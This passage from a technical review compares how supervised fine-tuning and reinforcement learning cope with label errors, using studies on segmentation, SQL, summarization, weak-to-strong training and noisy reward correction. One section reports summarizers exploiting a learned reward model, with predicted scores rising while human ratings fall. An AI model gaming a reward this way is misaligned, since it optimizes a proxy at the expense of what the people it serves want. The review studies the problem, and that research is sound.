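A threshold of 0.5 still accepts the correct answer, but it leaves more room for late answers than for early ones. A ten-second answer can earn the reward if it is up to 5.3 seconds late, but only up to 1.3 seconds early. If the model's answers vary at random around the true interval, more early answers than late ones fail, and training pushes the model toward later answers. Egashira and colleagues' one-sided margin in arithmetic probably had the same effect.

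Kimhi and colleagues measured how much the direction of mask errors matters in ordinary supervised training. They altered the masks in different ways and trained the same segmentation network on each version. They scored the results by mask average precision, which reflects both how well the network finds objects and how accurately it outlines them.

| Training masks | Mask average precision |
|---|---|
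| Unaltered | 30.1 |
| Corners moved at random | 29.7 |
| Each mask grown or shrunk at random | 28.2 |
| All masks grown | 22.9 |
| All masks shrunk | 20.9 |

Always growing or always shrinking the masks lowered the score by 7 to 9 points, while a random mixture of the two lowered it by less than 2. The network classifies each pixel as object or background, so when some masks are too large and others too small, the conflicting labels near an edge can roughly cancel. Supervised training can thus cope quite well with random imprecision without a reward. It handles masks that are consistently too large or too small badly, but an overlap reward would also teach the model those errors.

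### Faulty test sets

Imprecise test labels can change which model looks better. Kimhi and colleagues trained one network on the original COCO masks and another on a re-annotated set based mainly on LVIS, then tested both against each kind of mask.

| Training masks | Tested on original masks | Tested on re-annotated masks |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.8 | 30.5 |
| Re-annotated | 28.3 | 30.9 |

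The ranking reverses, as it did with two other network designs. Kimhi and colleagues call this the "Noisy Validation Illusion", since a model can score higher against the original annotations by reproducing their faults. But the re-annotated masks are not ground truth either, and the best score in each column comes from the network trained on the same kind of masks. Across the three designs, training on re-annotated masks gave a lead of only 0.4 to 0.6 points on the re-annotated test, while training on the original masks gave a lead of 1.5 to 1.9 points on the original test. Repeated training runs in the same study had a standard deviation of about 0.3.

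Yue and colleagues corrected the intervals in the QVHighlights video test set by hand and scored two models on both versions. Tempo-R0, which was trained with SFT and then GRPO, scored higher than an earlier model, Chrono, on both. After the corrections, the share of answers with an IoU above 0.5 rose from 78.5% to 84.7% for Tempo-R0 and from 74.8% to 79.7% for Chrono, and Tempo-R0's lead grew from 3.8 points to 5.0. With a stricter threshold of 0.7, its lead shrank slightly, from 4.7 points to 4.5. Under the faulty labels, similar numbers of correct answers from each model had been counted as wrong. Yue and colleagues also built Tempo-R0, so independent corrections would be more convincing.

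Click tests fall between these two cases. Yuan and colleagues judged whether clicks that ScreenSpot-v2 had counted as errors would have done what the instruction asked. About 21% of the rejected clicks from the three strongest models would have done so, compared with 3% of those from smaller models. The share was 14% on web pages and about 1% on mobile and desktop screens, where a control usually has only one place to click.

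Crediting these clicks raised the models' scores by 0.2 to 1.8 points. GTA1-7B gained the most, and its gap behind the leading model, UI-Venus-1.5-8B, shrank from 2.9 points to 1.7. Three pairs of models swapped ranks, but the models in each pair had been within 0.8 points of each other, and the audit was too small to settle their order. Differences of this size matter because the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was 1.15 points in 58 published comparisons on ScreenSpot-v2.

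## Real human errors in queries, demonstrations and comparisons

In most of the experiments so far, researchers introduced the errors themselves. Human annotators make errors for reasons such as misreading a table or running short of time, and the same reason can produce the same error many times.

### Wrong reference queries

BIRD is a dataset that pairs questions about databases with reference SQL queries. Zhu and Kang sampled 600 entries from its training set and checked them by hand. One author proposed each correction and another verified it. They corrected 372 of the entries, or 62%.

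They then used reinforcement learning to train five open models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original entries and on the corrected ones. The models could run queries and revise them before answering. A final query earned 1 if it returned the same result as the reference query, 0 if it did not, and −1 if the model left out the tags that mark its answer. On a test set that had also been corrected, models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original entries than when trained on the corrected ones. Training on entirely wrong labels lowered scores by about as much in the same authors' mathematics experiments.

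The verifier runs a query and compares its result with that of the annotator's query, so the check is not independent of the annotator. Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found several reference queries in BIRD that lack the keyword DISTINCT, which makes a query count each item only once. Suppose a question asks how many patients had an abnormal test result, and 40 patients had 55 such results between them. The correct query returns 40, but a reference query without DISTINCT counts every result and returns 55.

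If some of the model's sampled queries also return 55, the verifier accepts those and rejects the ones that return 40, as with any active wrong label. Because the verifier runs the queries, it can accept one that is written differently from the reference but returns the same result, which SFT on the reference text can't do. But the annotator's mistake still determines which result counts as correct, so this is the shared-label set-up.

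A wrong reference query doesn't harm the reward if it happens to return the right result. If no patient had more than one abnormal result, the wrong query and the correct one would return the same number. Such coincidences can also hide a model's mistakes. When Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 BIRD questions, they had to change the database for six of them so that wrong queries would no longer pass.

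They also ran 16 existing systems on that sample before and after the corrections. On two questions, the original labels were missing a DISTINCT, so correct queries from a system called CHESS were marked wrong. Faulty queries from SFT CodeS-15B, a fine-tuned model, were marked right because they made the same mistake. Over the whole sample, the corrections raised CHESS's score from 62% to 81% and lowered SFT CodeS-15B's from 56% to 52%. The pattern on the two questions is consistent with fine-tuning having taught the model the annotators' mistake, but two questions are too few to show that it did.

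Many of BIRD's errors are systematic. Jin and Zhu found 263 faulty entries in Mini-Dev, a set of 498 test questions. Nine miscalculate a patient's age by subtracting the year of birth from the current year. Six confuse a post's author with its editors, and three treat "K-12" as grades 1 to 12, leaving out kindergarten.

The 62% figure probably overstates the share of wrong rewards in Zhu and Kang's training data. *Understanding the Effects of Noise in Text-to-SQL* (Wretblad, Gordh Riseby and colleagues, 2024) found faults in 52 of BIRD's 106 banking questions, but only 22 had a wrong reference query. One such query matched clients to accounts by district, so it linked clients to other people's accounts. Most of the other faults were misspelt or vague questions. If Zhu and Kang repaired questions as well as queries, some of their gain came from clearer questions.

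Their test set may have had the opposite effect and hidden part of the damage. It includes corrections to 161 of the Mini-Dev questions, but Jin and Zhu's 263 faulty entries include those and 102 more. About a fifth of the test labels may therefore still be faulty. Where these errors resemble those in the training data, the test counts a model's learned mistakes as correct answers.

The study shows that human errors substantially harm reinforcement learning when the reward depends on them. It has no SFT runs, so it doesn't show whether SFT on the same 600 queries would have been harmed more.

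### Poor summaries and learned rewards

Reddit users often add a short summary, marked "TL;DR", to a long post. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models on about 123,000 such posts and argued that SFT on the summaries was the wrong objective. Maximising likelihood trains a model to put probability on every human summary, including the poor ones. It also doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as a different synonym.

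The first objection follows from the cross-entropy optimum, where a model reproduces the distribution of its labels, including their faults. The study's ratings are consistent with this. Raters gave the top score to 23% of the human summaries and 20% of the summaries from a 6.7-billion-parameter model after SFT. The model generated the most likely token at every step, which should have removed rare faults but not common ones.

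Stiennon and colleagues then collected comparisons, in which a person reads two summaries of a post and picks the better one. They used these to train a *reward model*, a network that gives a summary y of a post x a score r(x, y). If y⁺ is the summary the person preferred and y⁻ the other, the loss is

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

σ again converts log-odds into a probability, so the difference between two scores is the model's estimate of the log-odds that a person prefers the first summary. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the summarizer to write summaries that score highly, with a penalty for diverging from the SFT model.

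This raised the share of top scores from 20% to 45%. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an SFT model ten times its size. Longer summaries explain about a third of the gap between the two methods at 6.7 billion parameters.

The reward came from new human judgements rather than the Reddit summaries, so this is the independent-check set-up. The comparisons took thousands of hours of work, and Stiennon and colleagues lacked the resources to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries for SFT. The result therefore doesn't separate the benefit of reinforcement learning from the benefit of better information.

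### Errors that a reward model learns

Random errors in human comparisons act like random verifier errors. As long as they reverse fewer than half of the choices, they shrink the score differences between summaries without changing which summary ranks higher.

Suppose raters share a bias toward length and choose the longer of two equally good summaries 60% of the time. The reward model then learns to score the longer one higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More comparisons from the same raters make that estimate more precise but don't remove the bias.

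Reinforcement learning can enlarge the bias. With a drift penalty of weight β, the optimal policy gives each output its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the two summaries start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the longer one become 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1. The model then writes the longer summary 98% of the time, although raters chose it only 60% of the time. SFT on the summaries that raters chose would train the model towards 60%, as would reinforcement learning with β = 1.

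Stiennon and colleagues found a length bias of this kind in their reward model. They asked people to improve summaries with small edits, then tested whether the reward model preferred the edited versions. It did 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people did 84.1% of the time. When the edit shortened the summary, the reward model preferred the edited version 62.6% of the time and people preferred it 76.4% of the time, so the reward model's bias was larger than any bias in the human judgements.

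They also trained summarizers with weaker and weaker drift penalties against an earlier version of the reward model. People's ratings rose and then fell, while the predicted ratings kept rising. Under the heaviest optimization, the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. Plesner and colleagues' small model for judging computer programs failed in much the same way.

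Training and monitoring raters can prevent some of these errors. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which raters favoured summaries copied from the text, and the trained model mostly copied. For their own study, they trained the raters, answered their questions and monitored their work. These raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

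### Weak supervisors and strong students

In the summary study, people could at least tell which answer was better. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, were concerned with future models whose work people can't judge reliably. As a stand-in for the human, they trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model from the GPT-4 family on those labels. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

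(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

Across 22 language tasks with two possible answers, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. When the task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer, as a reward model does, students recovered only about 10% of the gap.

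The students copied some of their supervisors' errors. On a question with two possible answers, a perfect student agrees with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right, but these students usually agreed more often than that. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the errors.

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often peaked and then fell before it had seen every training example once. Since no examples had been repeated by then, the drop must have come from learning the supervisor's errors rather than from memorising repeated examples. Stopping training at the peak recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak required the correct labels.

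Burns and colleagues had more success with an extra term in the loss that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, and the student copied fewer errors. Like the loss −p, the term depends on the student's predictions being good, and with smaller students it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang and Sabuncu's compromise between cross-entropy and mean absolute error did not improve the results.

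The kind of error mattered as much as the number of errors. In one test, both models were simple classifiers that used numerical features of science questions. The supervisor used only some of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. When the labels were equally accurate but their errors came from random flips, the student did much better than its labels. In another test, Burns and colleagues wrote the supervisor's answer into each question, which made copying trivial, and average recovery fell from about 20% to 0.2%.

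Later theoretical work examines when a student outperforms its teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes work that attributes the gain to teacher errors the student cannot fit. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student outperforms the teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. According to the same paper, too much training makes the student overfit the teacher's labels.

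Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find a much larger gain in a simplified network, where the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error can cut the student's to a quarter. Most explanations assume the student has some advantage, such as more capacity, stronger regularization or early stopping. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies a case without any of these, in which teacher and student fit the same class of linear models and the student trains to convergence.

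*Trust Functions* (2026) reports that, in practice, training on a teacher's labels still falls short of training on correct labels. It treats the problem as choosing which of the teacher's labels to trust.

### Unreliable demonstrations and comparisons together

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, extended this design to written answers and also made the comparisons unreliable. They trained a small model on correct answers to half of a dataset and had it write answers for the other half. They trained a second version of the small model to choose the better of two answers. The tasks were GSM8K, BIRD and a set of general instructions mixed with unsafe requests that the model should refuse.

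After SFT on these answers, a larger model did better than the small one in all four pairings of task and models, but it still did much worse than the same model fine-tuned on correct answers. SFT therefore kept part of its benefit but left many errors for a second stage of training to fix.

That second stage was *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. With π₀ for the model after SFT, its loss for one comparison is

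−log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and a larger β keeps the model closer to π₀. This training has the same optimum as fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning with a drift penalty.

Unlike outcome-reward reinforcement learning, DPO uses no verifier to score answers, and each comparison marks one answer as better even if both are wrong. GRPO with an exact-match reward would give two wrong answers equal scores and learn nothing from them. DPO therefore lacks the protection that GRPO has when no sampled answer matches a wrong label.

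DPO improved on SFT when the comparisons were perfectly accurate, especially with a small β. When the comparisons were unreliable, DPO added little or nothing and sometimes lowered accuracy. A small β then let the model learn the errors in the comparisons, while a large β kept it close to an SFT model that had already learned errors from the demonstrations. Only a narrow range of β values in between gave any improvement.

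Ye and colleagues instead proposed using the comparisons to repair the SFT data, a procedure they call *iterative label refinement*. They split the demonstrations into two halves, fine-tune one model on each half, and have each model answer the questions in the half it has not seen, because a model tends to repeat the errors in its own training answers. The unreliable judge then compares each new answer with the old one. The new answers it prefers replace the old ones, up to 15% of the dataset per round, and SFT starts again from the pretrained model.

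The table shows accuracy (%) on GSM8K for a 7-billion-parameter model supervised by a 2-billion-parameter model. It includes three variants of DPO that other researchers designed to handle noisy preferences or overfitting better.

| Method after SFT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| IPO | 36.0 | 35.7 | 35.0 | 34.6 |
| cDPO | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |
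| rDPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

None of the variants stopped the decline. The theory behind cDPO and rDPO assumes that comparisons are flipped at random, but a small model's misjudgements follow a pattern. Ye and colleagues suggest that this mismatch is one reason the variants failed, along with the errors already present in the demonstrations.

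Label refinement also did better than DPO in the other three pairings. Replacing answers without consulting the judge lowered performance on every task, so the comparisons were necessary. The new answers were better than the old ones often enough that even an unreliable judge could raise the dataset's accuracy.

These results don't show that SFT tolerates errors better than reinforcement learning with a verifier, since both methods began with SFT on the same faulty answers and no run used outcome rewards. Ye and colleagues add that reinforcement learning with a separate reward model might behave differently from DPO. But the conflict over β should arise for any method that starts from a model that has learned errors, penalizes drift from that model and relies on a biased reward. Misra and colleagues' models recovered from corrupted SFT, but their rewards were accurate.

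Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with people, using Llama 3 70B and 1,000 general instructions. Participants had one to two minutes to write an answer and up to a minute to compare two answers. One participant, asked to explain a random forest, described an unmapped forest in nature. Another participant later replaced this description with the model's answer, which correctly described a machine-learning method.

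As judged by GPT-4o, label refinement improved the model more than DPO over two rounds. With DPO, the model improved slowly when β was large, and quickly before levelling off when β was small. The results looked most like the simulations with unreliable demonstrations and accurate comparisons, so the participants were probably better at judging answers in one minute than at writing them in two minutes.

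## Tests of methods that correct the noise

Ye and colleagues' iterative label refinement corrects the labels without changing the loss. Other methods correct labels before SFT or during reinforcement learning, or correct the rewards. If these corrections worked well enough, the choice between SFT and reinforcement learning would matter less. Researchers seem to have tested each correction with only SFT or only reinforcement learning, and not to have compared the two, both with corrections, on the same wrong labels.

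### Relabelling before fine-tuning

*RobustFT* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to check its training data before SFT. The model answers each training question twice, once directly and once after several rounds of reasoning and reflection. The label counts as clean if it matches both answers and as suspect otherwise.

For each suspect question, RobustFT finds the most similar questions with clean labels, adds them to the prompt as worked examples, and has the model answer again. It then prompts the model to combine this answer with the earlier reasoned one into a new label. Because the new labels may also be wrong, RobustFT keeps only the half that the model is most confident about, measured by the average log-probability of the tokens in its answer. It then runs SFT on the clean labels and the new labels it kept.

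The table gives the accuracy (%) of Llama-3.1-8B with 30% and 50% of the training labels wrong.

| Test | Before training | SFT, 30% | RobustFT, 30% | SFT, 50% | RobustFT, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.3 | 59.5 | 68.2 | 47.5 | 68.0 |
| ARC (school science) | 82.7 | 70.7 | 84.9 | 61.7 | 84.7 |
| PubMedQA (biomedicine) | 72.0 | 66.4 | 75.8 | 36.7 | 75.6 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 87.2 | 85.3 | 90.3 | 78.6 | 88.5 |
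| FPB (financial news) | 75.5 | 79.7 | 84.4 | 58.4 | 80.5 |

RobustFT prevents the damage that SFT does on noisy labels, but with half the labels wrong, it ends only 1.3 to 5.0 points above the model before fine-tuning. Much of its accuracy therefore comes from the original model. On FPB, ignoring the labels and training on the model's own answers gave 82.8%, better than RobustFT with half the labels wrong. The comparison includes no SFT run on clean labels, so it doesn't show how much of the gain lost to label noise RobustFT recovers.

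RobustFT corrects labels less reliably when the model is weak at the task. Llama-3.2-3B scored 39.9% on FPB before fine-tuning. After RobustFT, it scored 66.1% with 30% of labels wrong, but only 46.8% with 70% wrong. Iterative label refinement, a later method from 2025, depends less on the trained model's outputs because it also uses a separate judge.

### Correcting the reward

For a verifier that makes independent errors, the expected reward is FPR + J × r*, where r* is the true reward and J = TPR − FPR. Solving for r* gives a correction:

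corrected reward = (observed reward − FPR) / J

Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, so J is 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or −0.14. Right answers average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1, and wrong answers average 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. The correction fixes these averages, but individual verdicts are still wrong as often as before.

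El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, point out that this formula alone does nothing in ordinary GRPO. It subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another, and GRPO's own normalisation cancels both steps. They therefore apply the correction mainly to Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For ordinary GRPO, they replace the standard deviation of the noisy rewards with an estimate of what it would be without errors. With FNR = 1 − TPR and a for the average corrected reward in the group, the estimate is:

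true variance ≈ variance of corrected rewards − [a × FNR(1 − FNR) + (1 − a) × FPR(1 − FPR)] / J²

If the model answers a question correctly half the time, the example verifier gives 0.505 − 0.255 = 0.25, the right value for a fair coin. The estimate is rough in practice because the experiments use only five answers per group.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive two corrections. The "backward" correction makes the reward unbiased, as above. The "forward" correction only makes the average update point in the right direction, but it needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). One weighting with this property gives accepted answers a weight of FNR and rejected answers a weight of −(1 − FNR), which are +0.2 and −0.8 for the example verifier. Right answers then have an average weight of zero and wrong answers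 −0.7, so training shifts probability from wrong answers to right ones.

These corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right, that J is positive, and that the developer knows the necessary rates. A small J also makes the unbiased reward vary widely, because the correction divides by J. When J is 0.1, every mistaken reward becomes ten times larger. *Rate or Fate?* recommends measuring J early, before spending more on training.

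El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the rates from a fifth of the training set, using 747 correct answers and 747 that they had altered. A sample of this size estimates J to within about 0.11 with 95% confidence. But altered answers may be easier to reject than a model's own mistakes, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

The next table shows accuracy (%) on GSM8K after Dr. GRPO with randomly flipped rewards.

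| FPR | FNR | Qwen3-0.6B, plain | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, plain | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 74.3 | – | 65.7 | – |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 69.4 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 71.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 65.9 | 70.6 | 53.0 | 68.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 62.2 | 68.3 | 50.2 | 54.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 48.4 | 56.3 | 35.0 | 38.5 |

The correction helped in every row. In two of them, however, Llama did better with corrected noisy rewards than with clean ones, which correcting errors can't explain. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as a regulariser, but the reason may be simpler. They used one pair of rates for the whole dataset, so in Dr. GRPO the correction only multiplies every advantage by 1/J. This has much the same effect as weakening the penalty for drifting from the starting model. An uncorrected run with a weaker penalty might have gained as much, with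 either clean or noisy rewards.

When the noise came from real reward models instead of artificial flips, the correction added 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and 0.1 to 1.5 on programming problems. The smaller gains could be due to chance. In one comparison with ordinary GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues corrected the rewards but kept the usual normalisation. By their own algebra this should change nothing, but accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.8%. The drop looks more like variation between runs, although they take it as evidence that the variance estimate is necessary.

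Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by having a small language model recheck answers that the rule rejected, such as 12/36 when the label is 1/3. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when the artificial errors were false rejections that depended on format. With real verifiers, the two corrections added only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

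### Errors tied to particular questions

Reward correction fails on wrong labels because it treats all accepted answers alike. In the earlier dataset, 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and the overall TPR is 90% and the FPR 6.7%. On the question whose true answer is 12 but whose label is 15, the formula gives each answer of 15 a corrected reward of 1.12 and each answer of 12 a reward of −0.08, which slightly widens the gap in favour of the wrong answer.

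For that one question, the TPR is 0 and the FPR is two-thirds. With these rates, the formula would give −0.5 to each answer of 15 and 1 to each answer of 12. But anyone who knew these rates would already know that the label was wrong and could change it.

The forward correction, PGFC, was one of the methods that failed in experiments on Zhu and Kang's mislabelled mathematics questions, and it also failed on the human errors in BIRD. Models trained with PGFC on BIRD's original queries finished 5.1 to 16.3 points below models trained on the corrected queries, compared with 5.7 to 12.1 points for plain GRPO. For GPT-OSS-120B, one of the five models, PGFC was clearly worse than no correction.

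### Replacing labels during training

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* changes the labels instead. Its method, *online label refinement*, makes use of the early phase in which a model's most common answer improves even on mislabelled questions. For the first few passes through the data (five worked best in most tests), GRPO trains on the original labels. On every pass, the method records the most common sampled answer to each question and its share of the samples, pₜ. It then fits a straight line to those shares, with slope

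S = Σ(t − t̄)(pₜ − p̄) / Σ(t − t̄)²

where t is the number of the pass and the bars mark averages. The current most common answer replaces the label if S is above a threshold, usually 0.05, and if the same answer has been the most common on more passes than any other. Otherwise, the original label stays.

Suppose the label is 15 but the true answer is 12. Over five passes, 12 appears in 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 of the eight samples and is the most common answer each time. Its share of the samples rises with a slope of 0.0875 per pass, so 12 becomes the label. If all eight samples had been 12 from the start, the slope would be zero and the label would remain 15. The wrong label would do little harm, because it would be inactive.

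The paper trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics questions. For inactive noise, it replaced labels with strings the model was unlikely to produce. For active noise, it replaced them during training with wrong answers the model had just sampled. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six mathematics tests and three general ones. Before this training, the model averaged 24.8% on the mathematics tests and 27.7% on the general ones.

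| Wrong labels | Mathematics, plain GRPO | Mathematics, refined | General, plain GRPO | General, refined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% inactive | 44.5 | 44.9 | 60.9 | 62.1 |
| 30% inactive | 38.7 | 44.4 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| 50% inactive | 36.1 | 44.9 | 57.2 | 61.0 |
| 70% inactive | 36.8 | 38.9 | 54.7 | 58.2 |
| 90% inactive | 36.2 | 37.4 | 51.8 | 57.2 |
| 10% active | 38.2 | 44.0 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
| 30% active | 37.0 | 38.7 | 52.6 | 58.5 |
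| 50% active | 35.5 | 41.9 | 49.1 | 53.9 |
| 70% active | 35.0 | 37.2 | 46.7 | 54.8 |
| 90% active | 21.7 | 25.1 | 25.8 | 26.5 |

Refinement raised both averages in all ten settings. The size of the gain is uncertain because the results don't change smoothly with the noise rate. With active labels, for instance, refined accuracy on mathematics was higher at 50% noise than at 30%.

On this small training set, raising the share of inactive labels from 10% to 50% lowered plain GRPO's mathematics score by 8.4 points, although the model was never rewarded for a wrong answer. Part of the reason must be that the number of useful questions fell from 720 to 400. But a larger run with 2,000 useful questions and 2,000 with inactive labels still reached only 40.5%. Perhaps the questions with inactive labels also weaken each update, since GRPO averages over the whole batch. Refinement raised the larger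 run's score to 46.1%, and that of the equivalent run with active labels from 37.8% to 41.4%.

At 50% noise, training on majority votes alone, as in TTRL, gave 36.9% on mathematics, slightly better than plain GRPO with either kind of noise but well below refinement. Labels therefore seem worth keeping as a starting point even when half are wrong. A standard method from classification, which trains on the examples with the lowest loss, did very badly with active labels (18.1%). In GRPO, a low loss often means only that all the answers to a question earned the same reward.

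Refinement replaced labels on more than 40% of the questions, and over 90% of the replacements were correct. It reduced active noise by about 30%, but many of the original errors remained.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report the same experiment, with the same model and noise rates, in *DE-Venus*, a paper on a software framework for training with few or unreliable labels. The two papers share their lead authors, so this isn't an independent replication. The largest gains are also identical to the decimal (8.8 and 5.4 points with inactive labels, and 6.4 and 8.1 with active ones), so the newer paper probably presents the original runs again. It also describes a stricter rule, under which a new answer must beat the existing label by a set margin, but gives no separate results for it.

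A different test in *DE-Venus* shows the limits of judging labels by how training progresses. A company was training a medical assistant to respond with empathy, using written scoring guides that were sometimes ambiguous. Yang and colleagues removed the 28% of examples on which the reward had not risen between two passes. The model trained on the remaining examples scored 102.7 on a quality index that set the untrained model at 100, while the model trained on all the examples scored 104.6. A rising reward shows that the model is learning what an example rewards, which may not be what the developer wants.

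### When the model is consistently wrong

RobustFT and online label refinement both use the model's own answers as evidence about the labels, so they fail in the same way. Suppose a model calculates percentage growth as linear, as many GSM8K answer keys do. RobustFT would accept the faulty labels as clean, because they match the model's answers, and mark correct ones as suspect. Its confidence filter wouldn't help, since a model can have high confidence in a habitual mistake. In online refinement, the linear answer's share of the samples could grow until it replaced a correct label.

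The theory behind online refinement doesn't cover this case. It proves that a replacement is increasingly likely to be right as the number of samples grows, but only where the right answer is already more probable than any other answer. The experiments with active noise don't test the case either, because the noisy labels were whatever wrong answers the model had just given, not one mistake repeated across many questions.

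The majority answer is often wrong on hard questions. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the most common answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions. In another study, training on majority votes reduced the accuracy of sampled answers from 44.0% to 2.4%. Average accuracy can also fail to show the harm. In a third study, three models trained on self-generated rewards lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% new ones, yet their accuracy on a single attempt stayed level or rose. Online refinement is less exposed to this harm than pure majority voting because it keeps the original label until both of its conditions hold.

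Even a little information from outside the model helps. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, obtaining correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random. In another, the model trained on a majority answer only if a formal proof supported it, and it averaged 35.40 on nine tests, compared with 35.56 for training on correct labels.

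*DE-Venus* reports a similar pattern in assigning credit limits to loan applicants. On a scale where training on 500 labelled cases scores 100, adding 1,000 unlabelled cases with majority-vote labels lowered the score to 97. Accepting only the majority votes that behaved like the labelled cases during training raised it to 111, and a filter based on the model's internal representations raised it to 114.

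Self-labelling should also make the dataset safer for both SFT and reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning would have much less of an advantage on the errors that remain. Expected reward has its largest advantage over cross-entropy on wrong labels to which the model gives a low probability. Relabelling removes many of these, and the errors it leaves or adds are mostly answers to which the model gives a high probability. At a probability of 0.6, cross-entropy gives a label a weight of 0.40 and expected reward gives it 0.24.
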